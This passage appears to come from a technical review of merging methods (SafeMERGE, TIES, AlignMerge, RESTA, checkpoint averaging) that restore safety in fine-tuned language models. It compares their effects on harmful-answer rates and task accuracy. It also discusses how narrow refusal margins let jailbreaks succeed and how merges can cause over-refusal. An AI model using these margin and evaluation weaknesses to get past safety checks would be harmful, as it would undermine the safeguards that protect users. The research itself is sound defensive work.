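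It is doubtful that ρ identifies unsafe matrices. According to *SafeMERGE*, the test triggers a merge when an update is "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". But C multiplies the part of an update along each direction by a number that is never negative, so ρ can't be negative either, and an update and its exact opposite get the same score. Nor does ρ measure how much of an update lies in the strongest safety directions. Suppose post-training changed one direction twice as strongly as another, so that C multiplies the first by four times as much. An update split equally between them scores

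(4 + 1) / (√2 × √17) = 0.86.

ρ is 1 for an update entirely in either the stronger or the weaker direction. A low ρ means only that the update is spread over directions that post-training changed by very different amounts.

SafeMERGE could still work well, because adding a safety-trained update to nearly half the adapted matrices should help wherever they are. The researchers would need to merge the same number of randomly chosen matrices to show that the choice matters. As a control, they selected matrices by Euclidean distance rather than cosine similarity. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered maths accuracy to 42.1%, compared with 73.8% for the aligned model and 78.2% for the fine-tuned one. A mild mixture of two working updates shouldn't do that much damage, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

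The merging rule made a large difference. DARE gave almost the same results as linear merging, but TIES was inconsistent. On Llama-2 trained for GSM8K, it was safer than linear merging (5.8% harmful answers against 7.5%) and almost as accurate. In the other seven combinations of model and task, it erased most or all of what fine-tuning had taught:

| Model and task | Measure | Aligned | Linear merge | TIES merge |
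|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | Task | 55.2% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| | Harmful | 5.0% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Task | 73.8% | 78.5% | 74.2% |
| | Harmful | 11.3% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | Task | 54.6% | 78.4% | 56.7% |
| | Harmful | 14.2% | 10.1% | 15.5% |

*SafeMERGE* suggests that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may even reinforce them. The task scores suggest a simpler explanation, that the merge cancelled both the task update and the safety update, because these models returned almost to the aligned model's levels of skill and safety. Why the merge would do this is less clear. Trimming alone shouldn't have this effect, because the largest entries of an update usually hold most of its energy. The cause may be how the software applies TIES to LoRA's thin matrices. The failure doesn't contradict Kozodoi and colleagues' finding that TIES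 preserved refusal better than averaging did in their five-expert merges.

### Constraining the sensitive directions

A merge could also limit movement in whatever directions affect alignment most, in every layer. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *AlignMerge*, start from an instruction-tuned model and search for merged weights that minimize

L_geo + λ_align L_align + λ_bud L_bud.

The first term keeps the merge close to its experts, the second penalizes movement along alignment-sensitive directions, and the third sets a soft limit on the total loss of alignment. The λs here are penalty strengths, not positions on a line.

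Distances in this method depend on Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change to the weights alters the model's output probabilities. *The Geometry of Forgetting* gives the cost of a weight change δ as approximately

½ δᵀF_A δ,

where F_A is the Fisher information matrix for aligned behaviour. Suppose F_A has the value 100 for one weight, 1 for another, and zero elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 costs ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while the same change to the second costs 0.005. The merge can therefore accept nearly all of an expert's change to the second weight and must hold back the first. The approximation is reliable only for small changes.

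This subspace is better motivated than Safe LoRA's because it ranks directions by their effect on the model's outputs instead of by how far post-training moved the weights. It doesn't settle the objection by Ponkshe and colleagues, though, because the directions that matter most for alignment may also matter for the new skill, in which case a penalty that protects one would harm the other.

Roy and colleagues merged aligned models with task experts in five model families, including LLaMA-3 8B and Gemma 2. They report better alignment than SafeMERGE, MergeAlign and TIES, and instruction following and reasoning at least as good as the best expert's. Part of the alignment gain is expected, because their method optimizes one of the measures used to evaluate it, the Alignment Quality Index. The index measures how cleanly aligned and misaligned behaviour separate in the model's internal representations.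 A good score doesn't guarantee refusals, since Lee and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts often remained separable in models that had stopped refusing. The improvements that Roy and colleagues report in toxicity and in a judge model's ratings are more informative.

### What the repairs assume about localization

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for comparing repairs, order such methods by how much of the model they edit, and write that "choosing a method is choosing how much localization to trust". The five methods differ in this respect:

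| Method | What it mixes in | Assumption about where safety is |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | The aligned model's weights, everywhere | None |
| RESTA | The reverse of a harmful update, everywhere | One direction in weight space improves safety after any fine-tuning |
| MergeAlign | All of post-training, everywhere | None, but the two updates must not interfere |
| SafeMERGE | A safety-trained update, in selected matrices | A cosine test can find the damaged matrices |
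| AlignMerge | Task experts, with limits on some directions | Alignment depends mainly on a subspace that can be estimated |

If safety were well localized, the targeted methods should restore as much of it as interpolation does while losing less of the new skill. SafeMERGE did this on GSM8K, but it also used extra safety training, so its result doesn't show that targeting helped. MergeAlign made models very safe without any targeting.

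Another result from Thakkar and colleagues bears on which layers matter for safety. As an alternative to MergeAlign, they merged the medical expert with the instruct model by spherical interpolation. When the instruct model had a weight of 0.7 in every layer, 88.5% of answers were safe. A second recipe gave 92.3% safe answers, even though the instruct model's weight averaged only about 0.5 across layers. This recipe took the first and last layers from the instruct model and shifted towards the expert in the middle, where the expert's weight reached 1. If a few middle layers were the main source of safety, replacing them with those of an expert that gave only 29.7% safe answers should have done more harm. This is one comparison with one expert, but it's another reason to doubt that protecting the middle layers is enough.

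### Fixed prompts and narrow margins

All of these safety figures come from fixed lists of requests. *SafeMERGE* leaves out jailbreaks because its subject is safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning. Leaving them out can hide weaknesses in a repaired model. In the invented example, the refusal margin is 4 in the aligned model and 0.5 in a merge at λ = 0.7. Both refuse the plain request, but a jailbreak that lowers the margin by 1 would fail against the aligned model and succeed against the merge. Tests with plain requests could give both models a perfect score, and a developer who picks the largest λ that passes them will tend to pick a model with narrow margins. Ma and colleagues found that merged models that looked almost equally safe on fixed prompts differed greatly under attack.

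Even on fixed prompts, the results depend heavily on who runs the test. *SafeGene* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 37.8% for SafeMERGE on fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, against 40.6% for Safe LoRA and 33.8% for its own method. That comparison used SafeMERGE's default settings, while *SafeMERGE* reports tuning the threshold and the mixing weights on the test prompts. (A check with separate prompts, on one model and task, led to about the same threshold.) In *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), two other repairs based on a safety subspace lowered average attack success across eight domains only from 54.1% to 46.8% and 43.6%. Seth and colleagues point out that researchers typically test a repair on their own damaged checkpoint, with their own judge and their own choice of baselines.

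Merging can also introduce faults that the rate of harmful answers doesn't measure. RESTA and SafeMERGE both push the model towards refusing, and SafeMERGE often makes it refuse more than the aligned model does, so a developer would want to know how many harmless requests it declines. *SafeMERGE* reports nearly unchanged scores on IFEval and MMLU, but those benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* examined sixteen models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that merging can make parts of the generated text degenerate even when overall scores improve.

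### Checkpoint averaging by developers

Developers also merge checkpoints while building a model, mostly to improve its capabilities. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model made from three experts, for instruction following, function calling and general use. The developers trained each expert separately with reinforcement learning, starting from the same supervised checkpoint. They had first tried to train for all three together, but the model became worse at following strict instructions. They merged two experts by spherical interpolation, added the third in a second step, and chose the coefficients by searching over merged checkpoints. They also tested TIES and a short round of supervised training after the merge.

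The three experts share a supervised checkpoint, so merging them keeps any refusals that checkpoint had learned at full strength. Each expert's reinforcement learning could still have disturbed those refusals, and a search guided by capability wouldn't detect that. The maths models in *Sparsity Curse* show that merging models trained with reinforcement learning can go badly, although neither the models nor the coefficients were chosen to suit a merge.

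Other developers average checkpoints from a single run before post-training begins, when the model has no trained refusal that averaging could remove. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six pre-training checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones, consistently beat any individual checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports small gains in German from similar averages, but its developers kept the unmerged checkpoint.

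Averaging checkpoints in the same way during safety training would be a mild form of partial reversion. If the weights moved steadily in one direction over 24 evenly spaced checkpoints, a plain average of the last six would keep 21.5/24, or about 90%, of the total change. If the weights were mostly fluctuating around a fixed point by then, the average would lose almost none of the change and might remove some noise. A developer can tell which case applies by comparing the refusal rates of the averaged model and the last checkpoint on the same prompts.
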